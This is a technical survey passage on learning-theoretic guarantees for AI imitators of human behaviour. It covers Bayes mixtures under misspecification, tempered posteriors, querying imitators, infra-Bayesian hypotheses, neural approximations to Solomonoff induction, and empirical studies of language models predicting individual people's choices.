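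Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2017, show that Bayesian updating may take a long time to find the nearest member even in a simple problem. The set-up is as follows:

- The models predict a number as a weighted sum of up to 50 inputs, plus normally distributed noise. They all assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.
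- The data points are independent. Half of them are "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero.
- In the other half, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20.

The model class is wrong only in assuming that the noise is the same everywhere. It contains a four-input model with the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, which is the nearest member in KL divergence and also gives the best predictions of the outcome. Yet the posterior put most of its weight on models with many more inputs. Up to about 100 data points, the squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model. Predictions took much longer to recover when the class allowed 100 inputs. When the noise was the same everywhere, Bayesian updating worked very well with either class.

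The mixture's log loss was excellent throughout. The complex models together made very narrow forecasts at the easy points, which lowered the log loss there by more than it rose elsewhere. Until about 100 points, the mixture had a lower total log loss than the four-input model. Some overfitted member did better still on the same sample, so this is consistent with the rule that a mixture never beats its best member in hindsight. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss.

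An imitator's designer has to care about more than the accuracy of the mixture's next forecast, because that forecast can be good even when most of the weight is on members that are individually bad. If the imitator then continues on its own, it behaves like a single member drawn at random by weight, with all of that member's faults.

### Tempered posteriors

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise each model's probability for the data to a power η between 0 and 1:

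new weight of ν ∝ w(ν) · ν(x)^η.

With η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights never change. With η = 0.4, a model's 50-bit lead counts as only 20 bits. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior.

Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion fails because that criterion favors the same low log loss that hid the problem. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a list of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss of forecasting with a single model drawn from the tempered posterior, instead of with the average. It then picks the value with the lowest total. In the experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and, in the main comparison, only slightly worse when they were right.

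The proof that SafeBayes finds the nearest member has two main conditions. The ratio between any two models' probabilities for an outcome must stay below a fixed limit, and the prior must give enough weight to models close to the best one. The proof applies to an average of the posteriors over time, not to the latest posterior. It doesn't cover the regression experiment, which violates the condition on ratios, so the evidence there is empirical. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

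Tempering changes how quickly the weight moves, but the weight still moves toward the member nearest in KL divergence. In the earlier example, it wouldn't make the imitator prefer model A. Changing the target requires a different loss, and Jewson lists several that limit the influence of improbable observations. Such a loss would help a good model keep its weight after one odd slip, but it could also treat the person's rare and important choices as outliers.

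### When every mixture over the class is worse

Ryabko (2016) proves in *Things Bayes can't do* that there is a class C and a predictor ρ whose average regret per step relative to each member of C goes to zero on every data source. But for every prior over C, there is a source on which the Bayes mixture's regret grows in proportion to time.

The construction starts with a coin that produces a one with probability 1/3. For each typical sequence of tosses, C has a member that forecasts like the coin as long as the data follow that sequence, and forecasts the symbol 2 forever once they depart from it. Now let the data be one of these sequences:

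1. The matching member loses 0.918 bits per symbol, the entropy of the coin.
2. A predictor that simply uses the coin's probabilities loses the same, and ρ does too, apart from a constant.
3. A Bayes mixture also has to find the matching member. After T symbols, only members whose sequences begin with the same T symbols still count, and for a typical sequence their total prior weight is at most about 2^(−0.918T).
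4. The mixture therefore loses another 0.918 bits per symbol, or 1.84 in all. Giving all three symbols equal probability would lose only 1.58.

This can happen only if C is uncountable. In a countable class, every member can have a positive prior weight w, and the mixture's regret relative to that member never exceeds log(1/w). Computer programs form a countable class, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid mixing programs or a handful of networks.

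The data must also come from outside the class. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) covers the realizable case, where the source belongs to the class. For any class, if some predictor's average error vanishes on every source in it, then the average error of some Bayes mixture over countably many of its members does too. According to Ryabko, the same is true of sources outside the class on which some member's average error vanishes. Neither result applies to a person from whom every member differs by 0.05 nats per step, because that person is outside the class and no member's average error vanishes.

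### Errors that grow with the length of an episode

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies imitators that learn from n recorded episodes of an expert, each H actions long, and then act alone. The learner picks the policy with the lowest total log loss, as in language model training. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the expert's distributions over whole episodes, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no episode in common. If each episode gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected score is lower than the expert's by at most the square root of this error.

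If the expert's policy is in the class, the error is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of policies and n is the number of episodes. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the episodes. With a million policies, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.004.

If the expert's policy is outside the class and episodes last H steps, log loss may select a policy with about H times the error of the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data. For example, if the best policy has an error of 0.0001 and episodes last 1,000 steps, the selected policy may have an error of around 0.1. The possible loss of quality then rises from 0.01 to about 0.3.

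This happens because log loss penalizes a good policy for every step of a rare failure. For example, a policy might copy the expert perfectly except in one episode in 10,000, where it gives each of the expert's 1,000 actions a tenth of the correct probability. Its average extra loss is 0.23 nats per episode. A policy that is slightly wrong in every episode, with an extra loss of 0.2 nats each time, scores better.

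Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor multiplying the best policy's error is at most about H · ln W/δ for log loss. Here W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and a policy's. If W is infinite, there may be no finite limit. They then examine what other methods can achieve:

- The ρ-estimator compares each policy with every rival using a bounded score instead of log loss. It reduces the factor to a constant, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for large classes.
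- Training on several separate parts of the data, then using the ρ-estimator to choose among the few resulting policies, removes the factor of 1/δ cheaply.
- Blending each policy with the expert's own probabilities during training replaces ln W with roughly ln(Hn). This works when a small network copies a large one, but people can't report their exact probabilities.

No method that fits the steps one after another can avoid a factor proportional to H in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a class in which the best policy's error is 2^(−H), so it doesn't show that the factor is unavoidable when that error is larger.

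Under the cryptographic assumption that noisy examples of a hidden odd-or-even rule are hard to learn from, no efficient algorithm for a simple family of models with fixed features can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. This does not rule out a factor of √H. For two actions, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns K steps at a time and reduces the factor to H/K. With K = 10 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the factor falls from about 1,000 to 100, but the algorithm needs roughly 10^83 episodes for an accuracy of 0.01, if the unstated constants are 1. For now, the practical gains therefore come from the less demanding repairs, which do not reduce the factor of H.

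### Models that share a mistake

An imitator that could ask for help at the right moments might avoid some of these errors. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues asks when its retained models disagree, so it doesn't ask when they are all wrong in the same way. Suppose every retained model assigns probability 0.9 to the person accepting an invitation, but the person always declines invitations that fall on a religious holiday, which none of the models takes into account. The lowest probabilities across the models are 0.9 for accepting and 0.1 for declining. They add up to 1, so the imitator never asks. Because it learns only from queries, it never learns that the person declines on holidays.

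Even models that start out disagreeing can end this way. One example has two equally weighted models, which accept 20 and 80 percent of invitations, and a person who accepts exactly half. While the imitator retains both models, it accepts with probability 0.2, declines with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.6. Each answer shifts the balance between the models by 2 bits in a random direction. With α = 10^(−14), the imitator drops a model once acceptances and refusals differ by 24, which takes 576 queries on average. After that it never asks again, and it accepts either 20 or 80 percent of invitations.

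A tempered posterior with η = 0.4 would raise the average to 3,481 queries, but the outcome would be the same.

As a simple precaution, the imitator can also ask at random steps and compare the person's answers with the forecasts. If the 80 percent model were right, its log loss would average 0.72 bits per answer. Against this person it averages 1.32 bits, so a few dozen answers would usually be enough to detect the problem. Random checks are much less useful for rare situations. If the holiday invitations come up once in 10,000 steps and the imitator checks 1 percent of steps, it will check one of them about once in a million steps.

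### Sets of distributions in place of single models

Another remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe the person only partially. In Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) treats a simple case, in which a hypothesis gives lower and upper limits for the probability of the next bit. For example, the hypothesis that a person accepts a manager's invitation with probability between 0.8 and 1 can be true even if the person's other behaviour fits no model.

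Kosoy proves that, for a countable family of these hypotheses that meets certain technical conditions, a single forecaster's predictions almost surely converge to agreement with every hypothesis that is true of the source. The forecaster works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has gamblers whose bets are sure to profit if it is true, and the forecaster sets prices that leave them little to win. The theorem applies only in the limit, and it doesn't guarantee a correct forecast where the true hypotheses don't specify a probability.

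Infra-Bayesianism extends this approach to decisions. It judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. Its general hypotheses also attach a constant term to each distribution (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people, who may also react to what the robot did earlier.

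Their theorems assume that the environment always stays within the set given by some hypothesis in the class, but it can behave adversarially within that set. The agent's regret is relative to the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. For problems with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, regret grows like H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average per episode shrinks to zero. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) also leaves open when a low-regret method can run efficiently.

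Low regret is a weak result when the true hypothesis guarantees little. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) acknowledges that low regret in this sense is easier to achieve than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a technical introduction to the theory, calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though its author thinks the theory may be a step towards better ones.

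These decision theorems also require a reward, which an imitator doesn't have. It could instead treat the distributions in the set the way the querying imitator treats its retained models. If the rule is that the person accepts with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the imitator accepts with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. As long as the rule is true, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the person would. But if nothing narrows the range, it will keep asking the person on 30 percent of invitations. The designer can reduce that only by adding narrower rules, which are more likely to be false.

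## Neural networks trained to approximate a Bayes mixture

All the mixtures described so far combine models that someone has specified, and the person to be imitated may not resemble any of them. A neural network can learn to approximate a mixture over sources that nobody has specified, such as the people who wrote a large collection of text, from samples of what those sources produce.

### Why the best network predicts like the mixture

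Suppose that training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a source ν at random, with probability w(ν).
2. Let the source generate a sequence.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce its log loss on that sequence.

Nothing tells the network which source produced a sequence, so its training data are samples from a single distribution, Σ w(ν) · ν(x). This is the Bayes mixture ξ. For any predictor ρ,

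expected log loss of ρ = entropy of ξ + KL divergence of ρ from ξ.

The entropy is the same for every predictor ρ, and the divergence is zero only if ρ equals the mixture ξ. The mixture therefore has the lowest possible expected loss. Each source's prior weight in the mixture is its share of the training sequences.

For example, suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Of the sequences that start with three heads, 84 percent continue with a fourth. A network that minimises log loss must therefore give heads a probability of 0.84 at that point, which matches Bayes' rule. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the network adapts to a new source through in-context learning.

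Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review this argument and the evidence for it. The argument requires that the network be able to represent the mixture and that training find the right parameters. In one test, the sources were coins whose bias changed at unknown times, a case where a computer can evaluate the exact mixture. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total loss was within about 0.01 nats of the exact mixture's.

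### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to Solomonoff's prior. Running random programs on a universal machine gives samples from that prior. A network that learned perfectly from these samples would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's method.

To keep the computation finite, they limited the programs. Each one was written in a language with seven instructions, ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Uniformly random programs seldom print anything interesting, so they drew programs from a distribution that favours useful ones, which multiplied the yield of such programs by 137. They proved that the resulting prior is still universal under mild conditions, mainly that the distribution is computable and gives every finite program a positive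 probability. Changing the distribution amounts to choosing a different universal machine, so it alters the constants in the error bounds.

They trained transformers, LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences per network. Since nobody can compute the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, they compared the networks with an upper bound on it, calculated from the prior probability of the program that generated each sequence, with redundant instructions removed. Every network had a lower loss than the bound, and larger networks generally did better. This is a nontrivial result because the bound is calculated using the program itself, which the networks never see. But it doesn't establish how close the networks came to Solomonoff's predictor, because the bound is loose: it counts only one program per sequence, while Solomonoff's prior adds up all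 the programs that print it.

On tree sources, the networks could be compared with context tree weighting, which computes the Bayes mixture exactly for sequences of any length. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it at the training length of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs got only moderately worse. Genewein and colleagues think the transformers probably failed because they were never trained on such late positions.

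The transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on algorithmic tasks that were not in their training data, such as reversing a string. This suggests that they had learned some generally useful patterns.

Raising the limits on program length and running time brings the training distribution closer to Solomonoff's prior, but also makes the distribution harder to learn. If one-way functions exist, no network that is fast to train and run can match the mixture over all fast programs.

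### From random programs to human text

Genewein and colleagues argue that a large and varied collection of code, mathematics and literature can take the place of random programs. A language model would then approximate a mixture over the processes that produced its training text. They describe this mixture as highly biased but approximately universal.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* reports that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, compressed image patches to 48.0 percent of their original size and audio to 21.0 percent. The specialised formats did worse, with PNG reaching 61.7 percent on the images and FLAC 30.3 percent on the audio. A text-trained transformer with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of both kinds of data. Large models can therefore exploit patterns in data quite unlike text, although this doesn't show that they weight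 explanations by program length.

Other evidence counts against the Bayesian view. When the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian forecaster's predictions should not drift on average as it continues a sequence with its own samples. According to Genewein and colleagues, Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. The theory describes only a perfectly trained network, so these violations measure how far real models are from the ideal. They matter for an imitator because it has to continue from its own output.

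A predictor can also go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence. Suppose a demonstrator reads a private letter and then answers yes or no. A network trained on records of this learns that a yes is evidence of a favourable letter. If the network then samples a yes itself, it continues as though the letter had been favourable. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions. They describe a remedy by Pedro Ortega, in which the mixture's weights change only in response to the world, not to the agent's own actions. The querying imitator of Cohen and colleagues follows the same rule.

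### A small average error can hide a large one

Genewein and colleagues split a network's loss on a source into the source's entropy, the ideal mixture's regret, and the KL divergence of the network from the mixture. However, that divergence is an average over sequences the mixture generates. The network may be much worse on sequences that a particular source produces but the mixture almost never does.

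Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much worse. Suppose the network's expected log loss over whole sequences is within η bits of the minimum. Then for every source with prior weight w,

total expected squared error ≤ 1.10 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The logarithmic term also appears in the bound for the exact mixture, and approximation adds the η/w term. A source with weight w supplies only a fraction w of the training sequences, so an average excess loss of η over all sequences could fall entirely on that fraction, averaging η/w per sequence there.

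If η = 0.001 and w = 2^(−40), the exact mixture's total squared error is at most 28, but the penalty term is about 1.1 billion. Since the squared error at one step can't exceed 2, the bound guarantees nothing about the first 600 million symbols.

Li and Teng prove that this bound is tight apart from the constant factor. Their proof constructs a predictor that is very close to the mixture on average but bad on one source:

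1. Take a source that always prints the same binary sequence. Choose an opening stretch y of that sequence, and let q be the small probability that the mixture gives to y.
2. Start with the mixture's forecasts, but replace the next N forecasts along the sequence after y with 50 percent for each symbol.
3. Each replacement adds at most 1 bit of expected loss, and it matters only for sequences that begin with y. The expected cost is therefore at most qN bits, so N can be as large as η/q.
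4. The source itself always begins with y. Each replaced forecast has a squared error of 1/2 on it, for a total of about η/(2q).

By the mixture inequality, q is at least the source's weight w. If q is close to w, the error is close to η/(2w). For Solomonoff's mixture, Li and Teng find infinitely many sources where q is at most a constant times w. Each of these sources prints a length marker, then an incompressible string, then zeros forever. In the example above, with q equal to w, the predictor would treat about 1.1 billion perfectly predictable symbols as coin flips.

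The penalty almost disappears when averaged over all sources, weighted by the prior. The network's average error then exceeds the exact mixture's by at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007 in the example. At each step, the average squared error is the spread of the sources' forecasts around the mixture's, which no predictor can avoid, plus the squared distance between the network's forecast and the mixture's. The KL divergence limits the sum of these squared distances across steps to η ln 2.

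Both results can hold at once because the bad source is rare. Its total error of about 550 million, multiplied by its weight of 2^(−40), adds only 0.0005 to the average. A model can therefore score well on a broad benchmark and still predict one unusual person badly.

An η of 0.001 is also optimistic. The 0.01-nat gap in the experiment with changing coins is about 0.014 bits. A language model that loses 0.001 bits per token relative to its training mixture has an η of 10 over 10,000 tokens.

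### Giving a family of sources more training data

A developer can reduce the penalty by changing what the network trains on. Li and Teng consider a test in which no source's weight is more than C times its weight in training. The average excess error, relative to the ideal mixture for the test, is at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

If a family of sources makes up a share λ of the training data and the test covers only that family, then C = 1/λ. The penalty is then of order η/λ instead of η/w, however rare each member of the family is. With λ = 1 percent and η = 0.001, the average excess is at most 5.8.

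However, this limit applies only to the family's average. If the family consists of a million people, each with a weight of 10^(−8), the penalty for any one of them can still be around 100,000. To limit the penalty for a particular person, the developer must give that person's own data a substantial share.

The same theorem applies to fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues learning on new material. Suppose half the sequences come from the new material and half from the original data. If the network gets within 0.001 bits of this mixture, its average excess error is at most 0.76 on each half. Increasing the share of new material lowers this limit on the new material and raises it on the original data.

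For Solomonoff's mixture, the choice of universal machine has a similar effect. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, training on one and testing on the other can multiply η by about 4^c. With c = 20 and η = 0.001, the penalty is again about a billion. A guarantee that holds on average over random programs therefore gives little assurance about human text unless the machine suits such text.

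Li and Teng also suggest changing the training objective. If developers can label the sources by category during training, they can minimise the largest excess loss of any category, so that a small category counts as much as a large one. They could instead minimise the average square of each sequence's log loss. The penalty is then the sum of a term that grows like √(η/w), which is about 33,000 when η/w is 1.1 billion, and a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. But η then measures the gap in the new objective, and the Bayes mixture is no longer the optimum of that objective.

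### What finite data adds

A network learns from a limited number m of training sequences, so the random choice of sequences adds to the error from its limited capacity and imperfect training. Li and Teng prove that, for squared error, the expected amount added shrinks exponentially as m grows.

The expected log loss may be infinite for every number m of training symbols. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the learner must choose between a model that always predicts 0 and one that gives 1 a probability of 1/4. With probability 2^(−m), all the training symbols are 0, and the learner picks the model that rules out a 1. That model's loss is infinite as soon as a 1 appears, so the expected loss is infinite however small 2^(−m) is.

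In the proof, the exponential rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all binary sequences of 256 symbols are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−256), and the bound is uninformative for fewer than about 10^150 training sequences. Networks learn from far fewer in practice, so the theorem cannot be used to estimate how much data a developer needs. It also covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, and Li and Teng leave longer ones as an open problem.

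### The dispute over language models

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims that training a language model computes an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. A language model can compress text, and the model together with the compressed form of a string is a program that prints the string. Adding up 2^(−length) for programs of this kind gives a computable quantity that never exceeds Solomonoff's prior. Reducing the model's loss shortens the compressed text, which raises this quantity.

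Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that a lower bound can rise without coming close to its target. They note that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the bound is close to its target. This assumption looks wrong for short texts, because on an ordinary universal machine each of these programs has to contain the whole network, which can take many gigabytes, while a program that stores a page of text directly takes a few kilobytes.

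Zenil and colleagues base their main argument on the same equation as the case for meta-learning. A network that minimises log loss learns the distribution of its training data, and nothing in the loss gives shorter programs more weight. Any preference for simple explanations must therefore come from the data or the design of the network. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict the work of Grau-Moya and colleagues, whose training data came from random programs. We can't tell from the equation how closely a mixture learned from human text resembles a universal one, and that question remains open.

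In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) raises another difficulty with the comparison, which is that Solomonoff's method predicts one sequence, whereas a language model first learns from a dataset of many. Young proposes an ideal learner with a prior over universal machines, which it updates on the dataset before predicting a new sequence. The complexity of the process that generated the dataset bounds the learner's total excess error, so the average excess error per sequence shrinks to zero as the number of sequences grows. On this view, training on human text shifts weight towards machines that produce such text from short programs. This better describes what pretraining might approximate, but the ideal learner is uncomputable, as Solomonoff's is.

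Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment with 11,250 small mechanisms that generate binary sequences, such as repeating patterns and simple arithmetic rules. They chose 48 as targets, showed each predictor the first 16 bits of a target's output, and tested it on the next 64. The table gives some of the results.

| Predictor | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Log loss on the next bit | Targets recovered exactly |
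|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54% | 6.89 | 0% |
| Context tree weighting | 54% | 0.81 | 2% |
| Mixture of matching mechanisms, weighted by program length | 65% | 1.81 | 10% |
| Mixture of matching mechanisms, equal weights | 75% | 0.70 | 17% |

The two mixtures had a list of mechanisms that included the correct one. The transformer started from random parameters and trained only on the 16 bits, so it could not learn beforehand what kinds of mechanism to expect. Meta-learning theory predicts success only for a network trained on many sequences from such mechanisms. Zenil and colleagues say that the transformer does not stand in for a frontier language model.

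The experiment shows that knowing the right model class helps when data are scarce. It doesn't support weighting by program length, since equal weights did better. The targets were spread evenly over four families of mechanism, so there was no particular reason to expect short programs to be more common among them.

A later revision of the paper adds tests of 26 versions of real language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted sequences that used only three different digits, and Zenil and colleagues compared their log loss with that of a Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate, which uses only how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this estimate a weight of 0.1 can never have a log loss more than 3.32 bits above the estimate's. After 24 digits, every model exceeded that limit on its worst sequence, where the median gap between model and estimate was 36.5 bits.

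The threshold of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight, and a model of all human text could reasonably give digit counting a much lower weight. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the shortfall of the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gives digit counting a weight between 2^(−7) and 2^(−13). The shortfall of three other models kept growing. The test also discards any probability that a model gives to tokens other than the three digits, which was as much as 83 percent for one model. Some other measurements in the study changed substantially when the digits had spaces between them.

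The growing losses are evidence that some language models are far from an exact mixture on such data. But long runs of random digits are presumably rare in training text, and the penalty of η/w allows large errors on rare sources even when a network is close to its training mixture on average. These tests therefore can't distinguish a poor approximation to a mixture from one that is good on average but fails on unusual sequences.

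## Whether such predictors can imitate people at useful scale

Large language models are the obvious candidates for a general imitator because they have already learned from many people. Several groups have measured how well they predict human choices. Whether such an imitator can also have a guarantee depends on how many bits it takes to single out one person.

### Choices in psychology experiments

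In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on records of psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written as text. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an added set equal to 0.15 percent of the model's size.

The table gives the average log loss per choice, in nats, for people who were not in the model's training data. The cognitive models are specialised ones from psychology, such as reinforcement learning models with a few fitted parameters.

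| Test | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in Psych-101 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice the person made, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each individual.

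Predicting a person's next choice from their real record is also easier than generating a series of choices without it. Suppose that one of two options pays more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. A model that repeats the last choice will predict most of what people do, but if it continues from its own choices it will never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on this task with simulated data. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when it had to continue from its own choices it adapted less to the switch, and in some runs it never adapted.

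In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own choices didn't show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task using a different statistic, so the result depends partly on the statistic. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, the specialised model did better at both predicting and acting.

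*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and could be fitted to data from any source. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but an imitator only has to behave like the person it imitates.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used a larger dataset, with 208,021 participants. Models trained only to predict text matched human choices better than the assistants built from them in almost every comparison, and the gap was wider in newer generations of models. The text predictor is therefore probably the better starting point for building an imitator.

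### Predicting one particular person

An imitator has to capture what distinguishes its demonstrator from other people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The table comes from the 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5 except where the model was fine-tuned.

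| Predictor | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Language model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

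The fine-tuned model closes almost four fifths of the gap in accuracy between always guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. The decision trees, a much simpler method, do about as well as the best prompted model.

The same participants also played economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the language model given their interview and survey answers predicted their choices with an average error of 0.29. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. In these games, then, the interview and survey answers did not help the model do better than predicting the average.

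Results are also weaker when the questions are unlike the information given about the person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to over 500 questions from more than 2,000 people. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people to 19 new studies and compared their new answers with those of language models that had been given their earlier ones. Accuracy, measured as one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, was 0.748 with all the earlier answers, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The full set of answers helped the models rank people relative to one another, but the average correlation was still only 0.20.

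Training on behaviour helps more than prompting. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. It predicted individuals' answers with an accuracy of 0.504 across 29 domains, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models.

*Cross-Centaur* (2026) predicts a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. In one comparison, the log loss was 0.774 nats per choice with the person's own record, 0.798 with shuffled records and 0.810 with none. Using the person's own record instead of shuffled records thus reduced the loss by about 0.024 nats, or 0.035 bits, per choice. A longer or more relevant record might improve the predictions more.

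### Simpler predictors on the same data

Markov predictors do poorly on human language data. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that when people supplied the next word of a sentence, their answers correlated only weakly with the scores of a model that looks at runs of five words. Language models instead gave the human answers too little probability. In *Back to the Future* (2025), statistical models of human speech fitted better with word probabilities from GPT-2 than with those from a model that looks at one neighbouring word. The difference in log-likelihood was 1,785 units.

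A small Bayes mixture can beat a language model when the behaviour is simple. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, present a method called ROTE, which they motivate with Solomonoff's theory:

1. A language model reads a record of someone's moves and writes many short Python programs that might explain them.
2. Each program gives its predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others.
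3. Bayes' rule weights the programs, and the forecast is the weighted average of the most probable ones.

Ten people acted out routines, such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks, in a simple grid world. ROTE predicted their moves better than language models asked to predict them directly and a neural network trained to copy behaviour. Overall, it was about as accurate as human observers, who did better on some goal-directed routines. The language models had at most 16 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that ROTE would beat the strongest ones.

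The mixture inequality applies to ROTE only once its list of programs is fixed. If ROTE then averages all of 100 programs, starting with equal weights, its regret from that point relative to the best of them is at most about 6.6 bits. No such bound covers the language model's choice of which programs to write.

### The cost of a guarantee

If the person's policy is in the model class with prior weight 2^(−K), so that it takes K bits to single out, the mixture's regret is at most K bits. The limit on queries for Cohen and colleagues' querying imitator grows like 2^(4K). The table assumes two possible actions and sets α to a thousandth of the prior weight.

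| Quantity | K = 20 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the mixture's regret | 20 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Limit on the expected number of forecasts wrong by more than 0.1 | 700 | 35,000 |
| Proved limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities | 6 × 10^34 | 10^1215 |
| Queries needed in the worst case to avoid every mistake | 10^6 | 10^301 |
| Queries if each answer gives 1/3 bit against every wrong model | 90 | 3,000 |

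Someone who acts once a second for 16 hours a day takes about 1.7 billion actions in 80 years, so even for K = 20, the imitator could make a query at every step of a lifetime without exceeding the proved limit. A better proof could lower that limit, but not below the worst case in the fourth row.

The last row is the hopeful case. The simulated travel agent had a class of about 19 bits and needed 487 queries, which is much closer to the last row than to the others. Real people may give less evidence. At 0.035 bits per answer, as in the *Cross-Centaur* comparison, the numbers in the last row rise to about 870 and 29,000. A class of 2^1000 models would also need some structure that lets a computer search it.

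Starting from a pretrained model reduces K, because the prior has to describe only how the person differs from the model's usual forecasts. If describing a person from scratch takes a billion bits and describing the difference takes 1,000, the limit on the mixture's total squared error falls from about 690 million, which is too large to be useful, to a practical 693. The query limit, however, is still 10^1215. Even with K = 1, meaning two equally likely models, the theorem guarantees that the imitator asks on fewer than a tenth of steps only after about 10^15 steps.

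Nobody knows how large K is for a real person. Roughly, 14 demographic facts at 1.5 bits each come to about 20 bits, and 500 survey answers at 2 bits each come to 1,000. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.012 and the answers raised it by another 0.002. A 1,000-bit profile is therefore far from singling out the person's policy, at least with the models used in that study. If no finite correction makes the model exact, the person is outside the class and these guarantees don't apply.

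### A few trained imitators and a rule for asking

A designer could instead train eight networks to imitate the person. The system would take each action with the lowest probability that any network gives it, and ask the person with the remaining probability. This hybrid meets several of the theory's requirements. The class is finite, the designer knows the prior weights, and finding the lowest probabilities takes little compute when there are few actions. The networks can also use the whole history.

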